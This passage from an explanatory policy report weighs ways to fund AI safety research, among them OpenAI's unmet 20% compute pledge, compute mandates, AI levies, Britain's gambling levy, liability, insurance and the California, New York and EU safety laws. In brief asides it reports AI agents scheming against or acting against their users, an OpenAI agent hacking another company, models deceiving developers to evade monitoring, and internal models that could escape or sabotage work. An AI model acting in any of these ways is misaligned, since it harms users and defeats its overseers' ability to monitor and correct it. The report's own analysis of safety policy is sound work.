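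They argued that nobody knows whether technical work can solve the open problems in time, and that some may need breakthroughs. Without that progress, a careful developer has to choose between releasing unsafe systems and falling behind less careful rivals. Their list of problems extends well beyond alignment to include tests for dangerous abilities and defenses against cyberattacks, biological threats and large-scale influence campaigns. They justified the one-third figure by the size of the stakes and did not calculate it from what the research might achieve.

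No country has made the proposal law, and the leading developers' accounts don't show whether any of them meets it. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend very roughly $38 billion a year on research, so a third would be almost $13 billion. That is at least eight times what technical safety researchers could probably use well by the end of 2027. Defenses against misuse and expensive experiments on the companies' own models could absorb part of the difference. But a company that had to reach one-third quickly would be strongly tempted to count its chatbot training as safety spending.

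### What happened to OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of its secured compute over four years on controlling superhuman AI. The pledge shows how much can depend on how a share is defined. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed roughly six people familiar with the work of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up to work on the problem. One said the team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and nearly all of the commitment in the fourth year.

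In practice the team drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, managers routinely refused. Tech Brew, summarizing a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, reported that the team got 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

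In 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its compute went to safety research, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported that the company said it was still upholding the pledge. Chief executive Sam Altman added that the 20% covered safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

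OpenAI did say in its original announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it also said the compute was for aligning superintelligent AI, whereas "safety efforts" could include filters on today's chatbot. The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise.

A law could avoid most of this confusion by stating which compute counts toward the total, how much the company must use each year, and what work qualifies. It would also have to cover chip quality and let an outsider inspect the usage records.

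### The industry's own fund

Companies have also tried pooling voluntary contributions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the AI Safety Fund in late 2023, though its roughly $10 million also came from Jaan Tallinn and several foundations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round in which 11 projects, chosen from more than 100 proposals, shared just over $5 million. One grantee was building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and another was testing whether agents could carry out tasks that lead to large-scale harm.

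The fund could evidently find projects, but nothing obliged its backers to pay again. In June 2025, the nonprofit that managed the fund announced that it was closing. The Forum then took over the fund and said it would spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects.

### How a mandate could be enforced

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to set aside a minimum share of their compute for safety research and either publish the code and results or donate the compute to outside nonprofits. This is meant to make the mandate enforceable without having to separate safety research from capabilities research, since a developer that used the compute to improve its next model would pay the full cost of work its rivals could also use.

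Auditors would check that companies published everything, with exceptions for things like code that reveals a model's design. The minimum would start at about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies wasted all of it on capabilities, and could later rise to 25%. At Anthropic's rate of compute spending in the first half of 2026, those shares would be about $890 million and $4.5 billion a year.

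Requiring companies to publish would make some research less useful. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a company might keep its best models and methods out of the experiments to protect its secrets. Some findings are also dangerous to publish, such as a list of prompts that get past a filter on biological weapons.

A minimum share of compute for safety also doesn't specify which other work should get less. In Gan's model of competing developers, a higher safety share led them to take compute from customers and speed up capabilities research. The AI Futures Project would prevent this by also reserving 70% of compute for outside customers once AI can fully automate software engineering. With 25% for safety, that would leave only 5% for capabilities research.

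Gan compares taking extra safety compute from capabilities research with taking it from customers, based on how many services customers lose for a given reduction in risk. Slowing capabilities research delays both better models and the day when customers can use the compute that this research no longer needs. In his baseline, in which capabilities research takes half of all compute, customers lose less if the extra safety compute comes directly from them. When research takes more than about 64%, they lose less if it comes from research, because a cut of a given size then causes less delay. He notes that at least 73% of one frontier developer's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. If most of that was for capabilities research, the extra safety compute should come from there.

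Gan also finds that safety compute does more good early, since the knowledge it produces reduces every later danger. A mandate that starts at 5% and rises slowly would require little of it in that early period. A government could resolve this conflict by running the 5% trial now, well before AI automates software engineering, and having the higher minimum ready. IFP similarly proposes setting thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated AI research. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources toward making the automation safer or using existing AI more widely.

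### What a levy would raise

A levy of 0.1% on the four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 would cost Amazon about $220 million, Alphabet $200 million, Microsoft $170 million and Meta $140 million. The total, $730 million, would add substantially to the $1.3 billion to $1.8 billion that philanthropists expect to give. A 1% levy would raise $7.3 billion, which is too much for research alone, so some of it would have to be spent on other things, such as testing, computer security and defenses against engineered diseases.

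OpenAI and Anthropic would pay nothing directly, because they rent most of their compute. A levy on their compute bills would need a much higher rate, about 2.1%, to raise $730 million. This assumes the two companies' bills total about $34 billion a year, based on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft in 2025 and Anthropic's spending rate in early 2026. A charge on revenue would also reach them. At 3%, Anthropic would owe almost $1 billion a year, based on its sales in the first half of 2026.

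| What the levy charges | Who gets the bill | What it discourages | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | Companies that build data centers | New construction | Chips already in use |
| Compute | Developers and other users of AI chips | Training, serving customers, and safety experiments | Progress that needs no extra compute |
| Revenue | Companies that sell AI | Sales | AI used only inside the company, and free open-weight models |

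For now, profit would be a poor basis for a levy. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. It also reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The 0.1% levy would recover about 1% of that.

Capital expenditure is a useful basis for a levy because companies already report it to investors, though they define it slightly differently. Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites, and a levy limited to AI would encourage the company to classify as much spending as possible as something else. If only the cloud unit's share counted (about 65% in the third quarter), Amazon's bill would fall to $143 million. Charging a low rate on all capital expenditure is less precise but leaves less room for disputes over which spending counts as AI.

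### Who would bear the cost

The company that owes the levy may not be the one that ends up paying it. A cloud company can raise its prices, a developer can pass the increase on to a hospital, and the hospital can pass it on to patients. How much each pays depends on how easily its customers can go elsewhere. While capacity is scarce, cloud companies probably already charge about as much as customers will pay, so more of the levy would come out of their profits.

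Many economists dislike taxes on goods that businesses use to make other goods. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that a tax on chips, power or data centers builds up through each stage of production and becomes a hidden tax on the final product. *Future tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) distinguishes between taxing AI services that people consume and taxing AI that serves as productive capital. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Albrecht) draws on their work to distinguish a tax on owning hardware from a tax on using it, and opposes compute taxes in general.

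These critics mostly object to taxes large enough to replace lost income tax, and their objections are much weaker for a 0.1% levy. Even if companies passed the whole levy on to customers, it would add at most about a dollar to a $1,000 cloud bill. Economists usually approximate the waste a tax causes as proportional to the square of its rate, so a 10% tax would cause about 10,000 times as much waste as a 0.1% tax on the same thing.

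A flat annual fee would avoid even that small distortion, much as fixed subscriptions do in Tsoy's model. But a flat fee large enough to raise substantial funds would put small developers out of business.

### What current proposals would fund

*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes most of the American proposals in the table, and Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes Senator Mark Kelly's.

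| Proposal | Charge | What the money would fund |
|---|---|---|
| House bill by Sara Jacobs, Greg Casar and Valerie Foushee | 2% of the value of tokens (the small units of text that models process) or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more; the rates rise with unemployment | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
| Senator Ron Wyden | An excise tax, and smaller tax breaks for data centers | Partly help for displaced workers |
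| Senator Elizabeth Warren | A tax based partly on data centers' energy use | Investment in workers |
| Senator Bernie Sanders | A one-time tax of 50% of the largest AI companies' shares | A public fund that holds the shares |
| Senator Mark Kelly | A contribution of unspecified size | A fund for workers |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | 3% of revenue from the use of models | Redistribution, with no details |

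None of these proposals sets aside money for safety research, though Sanders's comes closest. According to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*, his tax would apply to any company once its annual AI sales passed $200 million, and the commissioners who run the fund would have to promote several goals, including public safety. They could perhaps press companies to do more safety research, but they would also have to promote workers' welfare and fair competition.

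Academics and campaigners have linked taxes to safety research more directly. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) proposes tax credits for safety research and rising penalties for companies that neglect it, and would redistribute the penalty money. *Data Taxation* (Sammet and Wale) proposes taxing the data that developers train on, partly to slow progress, and includes safety research among the uses of the revenue. An article in The Asset also lists safety research as one possible use of an AI tax, along with worker training and power grid upgrades. Gan notes that Charles Jones ends his paper on extinction risk by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

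New York has already passed a charge on large frontier AI developers, but the money will pay for oversight rather than research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large frontier developers will share the cost of a new state office that oversees them, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The state will have to decide who counts as a large developer and how to divide the cost, and a research levy would require the same decisions.

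### Britain's gambling levy

Britain has a working levy that pays for research on the harm an industry causes. Since April 2025, gambling companies have had to pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings. Online companies generally pay the top rate. The government expected to raise about £100 million a year, and divides the money by purpose:

- 50% for treatment, mainly through the National Health Service
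- 30% for prevention
- 20% for research, through UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder

The Gambling Commission, which licenses gambling companies, collects the money. Researchers apply for it to another body, which funds many other subjects and has no need to please the industry. Neither the commission nor the companies choose the research.

The earlier voluntary system resembles the AI Safety Fund. Companies had to give to an approved charity to keep their licenses, but they could decide how much, and the government complained that some gave as little as £1. In 2005 Parliament gave ministers the power to introduce a compulsory levy, but they continued to rely on voluntary payments for almost 20 years.

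At the top gambling levy rate, Anthropic would owe about $360 million a year based on its sales in early 2026. If a fifth of that went to research, researchers would get $72 million. An AI levy could reasonably spend a larger share on research, since AI has no equivalent of the people who already need treatment for gambling addiction.

The change also affected other funding. GambleAware, the charity that had distributed most of the voluntary donations, planned to close by the end of March 2026. If a levy paid for AI safety research, philanthropists might likewise move their money elsewhere, and the field could gain much less than $730 million.

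### How a tax can redirect research

A compulsory charge might also change what companies choose to study. Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous explain how in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, the economy can use clean or dirty inputs, such as solar power and coal, and scientists work on whichever promises more profit. The expected profit from clean research relative to dirty research is:

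(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

The subscripts stand for clean and dirty. η is the chance that a scientist succeeds, *p* is the price of the input, *L* is the number of workers who use the technology, and *A* is how advanced it already is. α is the share of machines in production. If the result is below 1, all the scientists work on dirty technology.

The last term can keep the economy dependent on coal. Coal technology starts out ahead, so improving it pays better, and scientists work on it and extend its lead. When people can easily swap one input for the other, the larger market for coal strengthens the effect.

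If clean research is half as profitable as dirty research, a subsidy that doubles its profit would make scientists indifferent between the two. If a carbon tax shrank the market for coal until clean research was 80% as profitable, a 25% subsidy would be enough. Acemoglu and colleagues find that it is best to use both, with the tax reducing current pollution and the subsidy redirecting research. Relying on the tax for both purposes would be needlessly expensive. The subsidy can end once clean technology has caught up, provided that clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. Delay makes the switch more costly because dirty technology keeps improving.

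In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre looked for this effect in the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. They compared companies that had to buy or hold permits for their emissions with similar companies that didn't. They could do this because the rules apply only to plants above a certain size, so one company could be regulated while another in the same industry wasn't. The regulated companies' low-carbon patents rose by as much as 10%, with no sign that their other patents fell. But those companies produced only a small part of Europe's low-carbon inventions, so the total rose by only about 1%.

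The permit price was low for much of the period, and a higher price might have had more effect, but the result suggests that a modest charge changes research only slightly. If OpenAI and Anthropic spend 5% of their research money on safety, increasing that amount by 10% would add about $190 million a year. A levy of 0.1% on capital expenditure would raise almost four times as much, even if companies' priorities stayed the same.

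### Does the carbon comparison hold for AI?

Most safety research improves or monitors a capable model, so safety and capability are closer to complements than substitutes. An AI customer can't buy safety in place of capability the way a power company can replace a coal plant with a wind farm. That weakens the case for a temporary subsidy, since each new generation of models may need new safety work and safety research may always need support.

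Some choices between AI designs resemble the choice between coal and wind. A developer could build a model that reasons in text people can read, or a cheaper one that does most of its reasoning internally. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies agreeing to use safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If developers put years of work into the less readable design, its advantage will grow, just as coal's did. A charge on models that auditors can't monitor, and grants for research on readable ones, would follow the logic of Acemoglu and colleagues quite closely.

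Governments can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide but have no comparable measure of the danger from a training run. Compute is the usual substitute, but it measures danger poorly. A compute tax would apply the same rate to testing whether a model deceives its users as to making the model more capable. It would also reward finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, which is capabilities research. A carbon tax doesn't have this problem, because its purpose is to reduce the burning of fuels such as coal.

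The comparison therefore supports taxing particular dangerous designs or practices once regulators can identify them. It gives little support for using a general compute tax to steer research toward safety, though such a tax could still raise money.

### Moving abroad

A levy on data centers gives companies a reason to build elsewhere. A 0.1% levy would add $10 million to the cost of a $10 billion site, which is small compared with differences in power prices and local tax breaks. A 5% levy would add $500 million, enough that companies would consider it when choosing where to build.

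Britain's gambling levy offers a partial solution. Since 2014, any company that takes bets from customers in Britain has needed a British license, even if it operates from Gibraltar, and the levy applies to its British business. A government could similarly charge AI companies on their sales to local customers, so moving a data center abroad would not reduce the charge. This would work well for chatbots and business software, but badly for a developer that used its best model only for its own research, which may be the most dangerous use.

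Mandates are harder to apply across borders because auditors need access to the company and its compute records. A developer could meet a 25% safety minimum in the US and do its capabilities research through a subsidiary abroad, unless the rule covered the whole corporate group.

### Large and small companies

A percentage levy would scale with a company's size, but the costs of complying with a mandate don't shrink in the same way for smaller companies. If audits and records cost $5 million a year, that is 0.03% of OpenAI's research spending in 2025, but 5% for a developer that spends $100 million on research. A small developer with only one good idea to sell would also lose more from publishing its code.

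An exemption would solve most of this. Sanders's threshold of $200 million in annual AI sales would spare most startups, and New York charges only large developers. A sharp threshold encourages companies to stay just below it, so it would be better to charge only for spending above a certain amount. At a rate of 0.1%, exempting the first $1 billion of capital expenditure would save each of the four largest spenders only $1 million.

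Large companies could also gain by influencing the body that spends the money. Their employees on its board might steer grants toward problems the companies would otherwise have paid to solve themselves. Britain avoids much of this risk with its gambling levy by giving the research money to an existing funder. That might work less well for AI, because AI experts without ties to the companies are scarcer than gambling researchers without ties to bookmakers.

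### Keeping the money for research

Politicians may spend a levy meant for safety research on something else. Several American states have used phone charges meant for emergency call centers to pay for other things, as the Federal Communications Commission has repeatedly reported to Congress. An AI safety fund would be easy to divert to workers displaced by AI, because they far outnumber safety researchers and taxing AI on their behalf is popular. In one poll that Ramzanali cites, 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to help those workers.

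Reserving the money by law doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend it. From 1983, American nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour toward a permanent storage site for their waste. The government never opened one, and it stopped collecting the fee in 2014 under a court order. Tens of billions of dollars remain in the fund, partly because Congress has to approve any spending from it.

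An AI levy would need a body that can spend the money without a new vote each year, a published list of what it funds, and a reserve. Capital expenditure roughly doubled in 2026 and could fall just as fast. If it did, a fund without a reserve would have to dismiss the researchers it had just hired. If the fund spent $500 million of its first $730 million and kept the rest, it could spend the same amount the next year even if the levy's income fell by about 60%.

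## Do liability, insurance and safety rules change company budgets?

Lawsuits, insurance and safety rules all give AI companies reasons to prevent harm, but there is little sign so far that they have raised spending on safety research. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, works poorly for disasters that would bankrupt a company or that nobody can trace to it. Compulsory insurance could help, though insurers would mostly fund work on products their customers already sell. Safety laws in California and New York mainly require paperwork, and the EU also requires testing, but none of the three requires research.

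### How liability changes a budget

Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $10 billion. A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $50 million of expected harm a year. Buying the safeguard would leave the developer $20 million a year worse off if it never had to pay for such harm, but $30 million a year better off on average if courts made it pay for all of it.

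| What happens after an accident | Expected payments the safeguard avoids | Developer's gain or loss from buying it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays in full | $50 million | +$30 million |
| It has only $3 billion of assets | $15 million | −$5 million |
| Victims can prove the cause in three cases out of ten | $15 million | −$5 million |
| It pays 15 years later (discounted at 10% a year) | $12 million | −$8 million |
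| Nobody is left to sue | 0 | −$20 million |

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. In 2025, Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, several startups couldn't, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have to raise the money from investors. Anthropic now holds far more than $20 billion, which supports his conclusion that a lack of assets isn't the main problem for the largest developers. A lack of assets would still matter in a disaster as costly as a pandemic, because the damages could exceed what any company owns.

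Proving what caused the harm may be harder. If a criminal uses a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the victims have to show that the chatbot made a difference, and the developer can blame the criminal. When many companies' AI agents interact and something goes wrong, there may be no single company to sue.

Damages can't undo a death, and no court can award them after human extinction. As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If an accident that cost $100 million had a 1% chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster that couldn't be compensated, a court could add $1 billion in damages. A judge would have to estimate that probability, and experts would disagree about it.

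The legal standard especially affects the incentive to do research. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than it should have, and Trout notes that courts in practice compare its conduct with the rest of the industry's. A developer that matches its rivals is therefore fairly safe from lawsuits and gains little from discovering a better method, which might even raise the standard it is held to. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm however careful it was, so it gains from any method that prevents it.

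Older industries give some evidence on research budgets. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that American manufacturers facing higher liability costs generally did more product innovation, but that very high costs reduced it. Much of that innovation had nothing to do with safety, so the study is only an indirect guide to what AI developers would do.

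### The state suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The complaints also cite AI agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests such agents.

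The states also list OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote more of its compute to safety research as part of a false appearance of safety. This makes the 20% pledge a legal problem as well as an embarrassment. Other companies could respond by keeping their promises, but it would be cheaper to promise less, and a developer that never names a share of compute can't mislead anyone about it.

OpenAI doesn't publish a safety budget, so outsiders can't tell whether the lawsuits have changed it, but they can see changes to the product. In August, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Florida had sued two months earlier, and private plaintiffs had already filed other suits, so legal pressure may have played a part. The watchdog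 group Common Sense Media says some of the protections don't work as intended.

OpenAI also says it is reviewing "misaligned models", which is closer to safety research. But one of its agents had hacked into another AI company in July, and OpenAI would probably have investigated that even without a lawsuit.

A settlement might resemble the one Meta reached in August, when it agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle claims by nearly every state. The payment is about half of Meta's capital expenditure in one quarter, but almost as much as OpenAI spent on research in all of 2025. OpenAI would take a similar threat seriously. The threat would most directly encourage age checks, crisis responses and more careful advertising, because the plaintiffs' complaints concern these areas.

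The states could ask for research money as part of a settlement. After the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, BP and the drilling company Transocean settled criminal charges in agreements that gave the US National Academy of Sciences $500 million for a 30-year research program, which includes offshore drilling safety. Such settlements are one of the clearest ways for liability to fund independent research, though these came only after a disaster that killed 11 people.

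### What insurers could add

Insurance can make companies less careful because someone else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counteract it through the prices they charge, the precautions they require and the research they fund. Trout sets out when these efforts are likely to outweigh the moral hazard.

If the law made the developer in the table with $3 billion of assets insure against the full $10 billion loss, a premium equal to the expected damage would be $100 million a year, or $50 million with the safeguard. The developer would save $50 million in premiums by spending $20 million on the safeguard, even though it could never have paid the full damages itself. This incentive works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists and works. If the insurer charges everyone the same, the developer is better off without the safeguard.

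Insurers can make customers safer by monitoring them closely. In a study of American car insurance that Trout cites, drivers who agreed to be monitored were already safer than average, and they became about 30% safer once monitoring began. Insurers can also refuse to cover customers who lack basic precautions. Many cyber insurers, for instance, require a second check, such as a code sent to a phone, when employees log in.

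Trout expects insurance to help most where other incentives are weakest, which in AI means catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers. Several conditions make insurers more likely to succeed:

- They cover a few large companies, so that inspecting each one is worth the cost. Insurance staff told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones.
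- They specialize in one industry. The best results usually come from mutuals, insurers that their customers own.
- They face little competition. If one insurer pays for research that makes a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price without having paid for the research.
- Liability is clear and strict, so that preventing accidents costs less than helping customers avoid blame.
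- The damage appears quickly, and someone can trace it to the policyholder.

Trout therefore proposes requiring a few frontier developers to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. The policies could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. He would also bar companies from using captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent, because a captive has no more reason than its parent to worry about harm to outsiders. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, it would make insurers set up a joint association that charged higher premiums.

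The cover would be expensive. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout for policies of a few hundred million dollars, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects ordinary insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If five developers each paid that much and their mutual spent a tenth of the premiums on research, that would fund $60 million to $100 million of research a year, roughly the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

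### How insurance worked in other industries

Car insurers have the best record of funding shared research. They paid for an institute that rated how well cars protect people in a crash long before the US government did, and they lobbied to make airbags compulsory. A few large insurers could organize this much more easily than millions of drivers.

Nuclear power is closer to frontier AI, because it has few operators and a small chance of an enormous accident. American operators belong to an industry institute that inspects plants and does research, and its findings affect what the industry's mutual insurer charges them. The insurer that covers harm to the public employs its own nuclear engineers. Operators had liability insurance before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, but they created the institute and the mutual only afterward. Since 1975 the law had also required them to share the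 cost of a very large accident, but only after it happened. Trout sees this as a reason to collect premiums in advance. Government inspectors could also take away a plant's license, so insurance alone doesn't explain the industry's later safety.

Evidence from pollution insurance fits Trout's emphasis on large risks. Insurance against major accidents, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance for small, frequent pollution had little effect or made companies less careful.

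Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent for AI. Most policies have low limits or exclude the worst attacks, and the technology changes faster than insurers can gather data on losses. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that insurance can do much to regulate AI, found that insurers also hired lawyers who helped companies keep damaging information about breaches secret. This lowers the insurer's costs but makes it harder for others to learn from the breach. An AI developer could likewise avoid tests whose results might end up in court.

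Insurers also fail when they don't foresee a danger. Many stopped offering affordable terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and long Covid-19 lockdowns surprised those that covered business interruptions. Insurers can also react too late. Workers inhaled asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s but sued decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change what their employers had done.

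### What AI policies cover and exclude

Trout wrote in late 2025 that general business policies probably covered most of the losses AI had caused, such as those from false information, faulty code or copyright violations. Few policies mentioned AI, so an insurer could dispute a claim, although courts tend to read unclear policies in the customer's favor. As losses grew, more insurers began to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

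Other insurers had begun to sell separate AI cover, including the established companies Munich Re and Chubb and startups such as Armilla, Testudo and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. These products covered small and medium losses to customers. Existing policies almost always excluded acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, and they capped each claim well below the cost of a catastrophe.

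The market is therefore growing mainly where developers already have commercial reasons to improve their products, and it gives them little new reason to prevent catastrophes.

### Why exploratory research would still lack money

Exploratory safety research costs money long before it produces anything, and rivals can copy the results. Trout argues that it will therefore remain undersupplied, especially because the field is young and many basic discoveries probably remain. He estimated that research on AI control and on tests for dangerous abilities was only about a year old when he wrote.

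A mutual insurer that covered every frontier developer would solve part of this problem. If research costing $30 million cut expected claims by $10 million at each of five developers, no developer would fund it alone, but the mutual would gain $20 million. Trout expects research on AI control, tests for dangerous abilities and possibly interpretability to benefit.

He does not expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI, because these would not reduce claims on products their customers sell now. Britain's program on mathematical safety guarantees, for example, would still need public money. A single insurer might also resist some research if courts used a negligence standard, because a better method could make all its other customers look careless.

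The most serious doubt about the scheme is whether insurers can price risk well. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to struggle to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout replies that insurers could at least charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale or sell to riskier industries. That might discourage developers from deploying models too widely, but it wouldn't reward better safety research, because the research wouldn't change the premium.

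### What the safety laws require

Liability and insurance leave companies to decide how to prevent harm. Safety laws can require specific measures before anything goes wrong, though current laws leave most decisions to the developers.

| Law | Testing | Paperwork | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Whatever the company's own framework promises | Published framework, report on each new model, risk summaries, incident reports | None |
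| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a disclosure filed with the state | None |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluations, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave | Technical documents, risk assessments, incident reports | None |

*California SB 53* (2025), a law in the AGORA database of AI legislation, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, what they do about them and how they protect their models from theft. For each new model, they must produce a report that summarizes the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also describe their approach to outside evaluation, but the law doesn't require them to hire outside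 evaluators.

Developers also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

New York almost went further and banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul objected that the bill's broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity". Legislators replaced it with a text close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines to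 a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Of the current rules, the EU's rules for general-purpose models come closest to setting a minimum budget for safety work. They have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers under them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, keep them secure and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers signed and Meta rejected, describes how to comply. It calls for outside evaluators in many cases, and for giving evaluation teams enough time, staff and compute.

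Congress has not passed a comparable law. A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers to put advanced systems through a government testing program before release. A second bill, by Hawley and Dick Durbin, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the draft, evaluators would not need a license and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that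 part.

### Do these rules cost enough to matter?

California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law probably adds little to what they would have done anyway. Its main effect is to stop a company from quietly abandoning its framework or lying about it. That also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, much as the suits against OpenAI discourage ambitious promises.

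Fines in the two states are tiny compared with the companies' spending. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic spent on compute about every half hour in the first half of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which would be almost $1 billion at Anthropic's sales rate in the same period. Avoiding a fine of that size could justify funding a large testing department.

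Following the rules is also cheap. Employing 30 people to write frameworks and reports would cost a developer $10.5 million a year, at the $350,000 each that IFP assumes for technical staff. That is about 0.05% of OpenAI's research spending in 2025. The work would count as research only if the staff learned something new about how to make models safe.

Testing rules have more potential to fund safety research because they create customers for independent evaluators. If five developers each released four major models a year and paid $2 million for an outside evaluation of each, evaluators would earn $40 million a year. They could spend some of that on developing better tests, and a rule requiring the best available methods would push every developer to adopt them. But an evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to overlook problems. A regulator could reduce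 this conflict of interest by assigning evaluators to companies or having an insurer choose them.

Requiring developers to meet safety conditions before releasing a model could affect budgets much more. Anthropic's sales averaged about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model were responsible for a fifth of sales, delaying it by a month would cost more than $500 million in sales. If the developer had to solve a safety problem before release, it would pay a great deal for research that solved the problem sooner. Drug companies similarly pay for clinical trials because they can't sell a drug without them.

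The effect of a safety rule on company budgets depends partly on who has the burden of proof. A developer that must show its model is acceptably safe has to pay for the research needed to produce that evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that the model was dangerous, so the developer could often release it without resolving difficult questions about its safety. No current American law puts the burden on the developer. A condition on release would also do little about models that companies use only internally, which could still escape or sabotage the company's work.

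The laws may help outside researchers more cheaply by giving them information. California must publish an annual summary of reported incidents starting in 2027, but the reports themselves are exempt from public records requests. A researcher might learn that five models deceived their developers, but not how they did it. SB 53 also starts planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that academics could use, but the planning does not fund any computers.

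### Slower adoption and small companies

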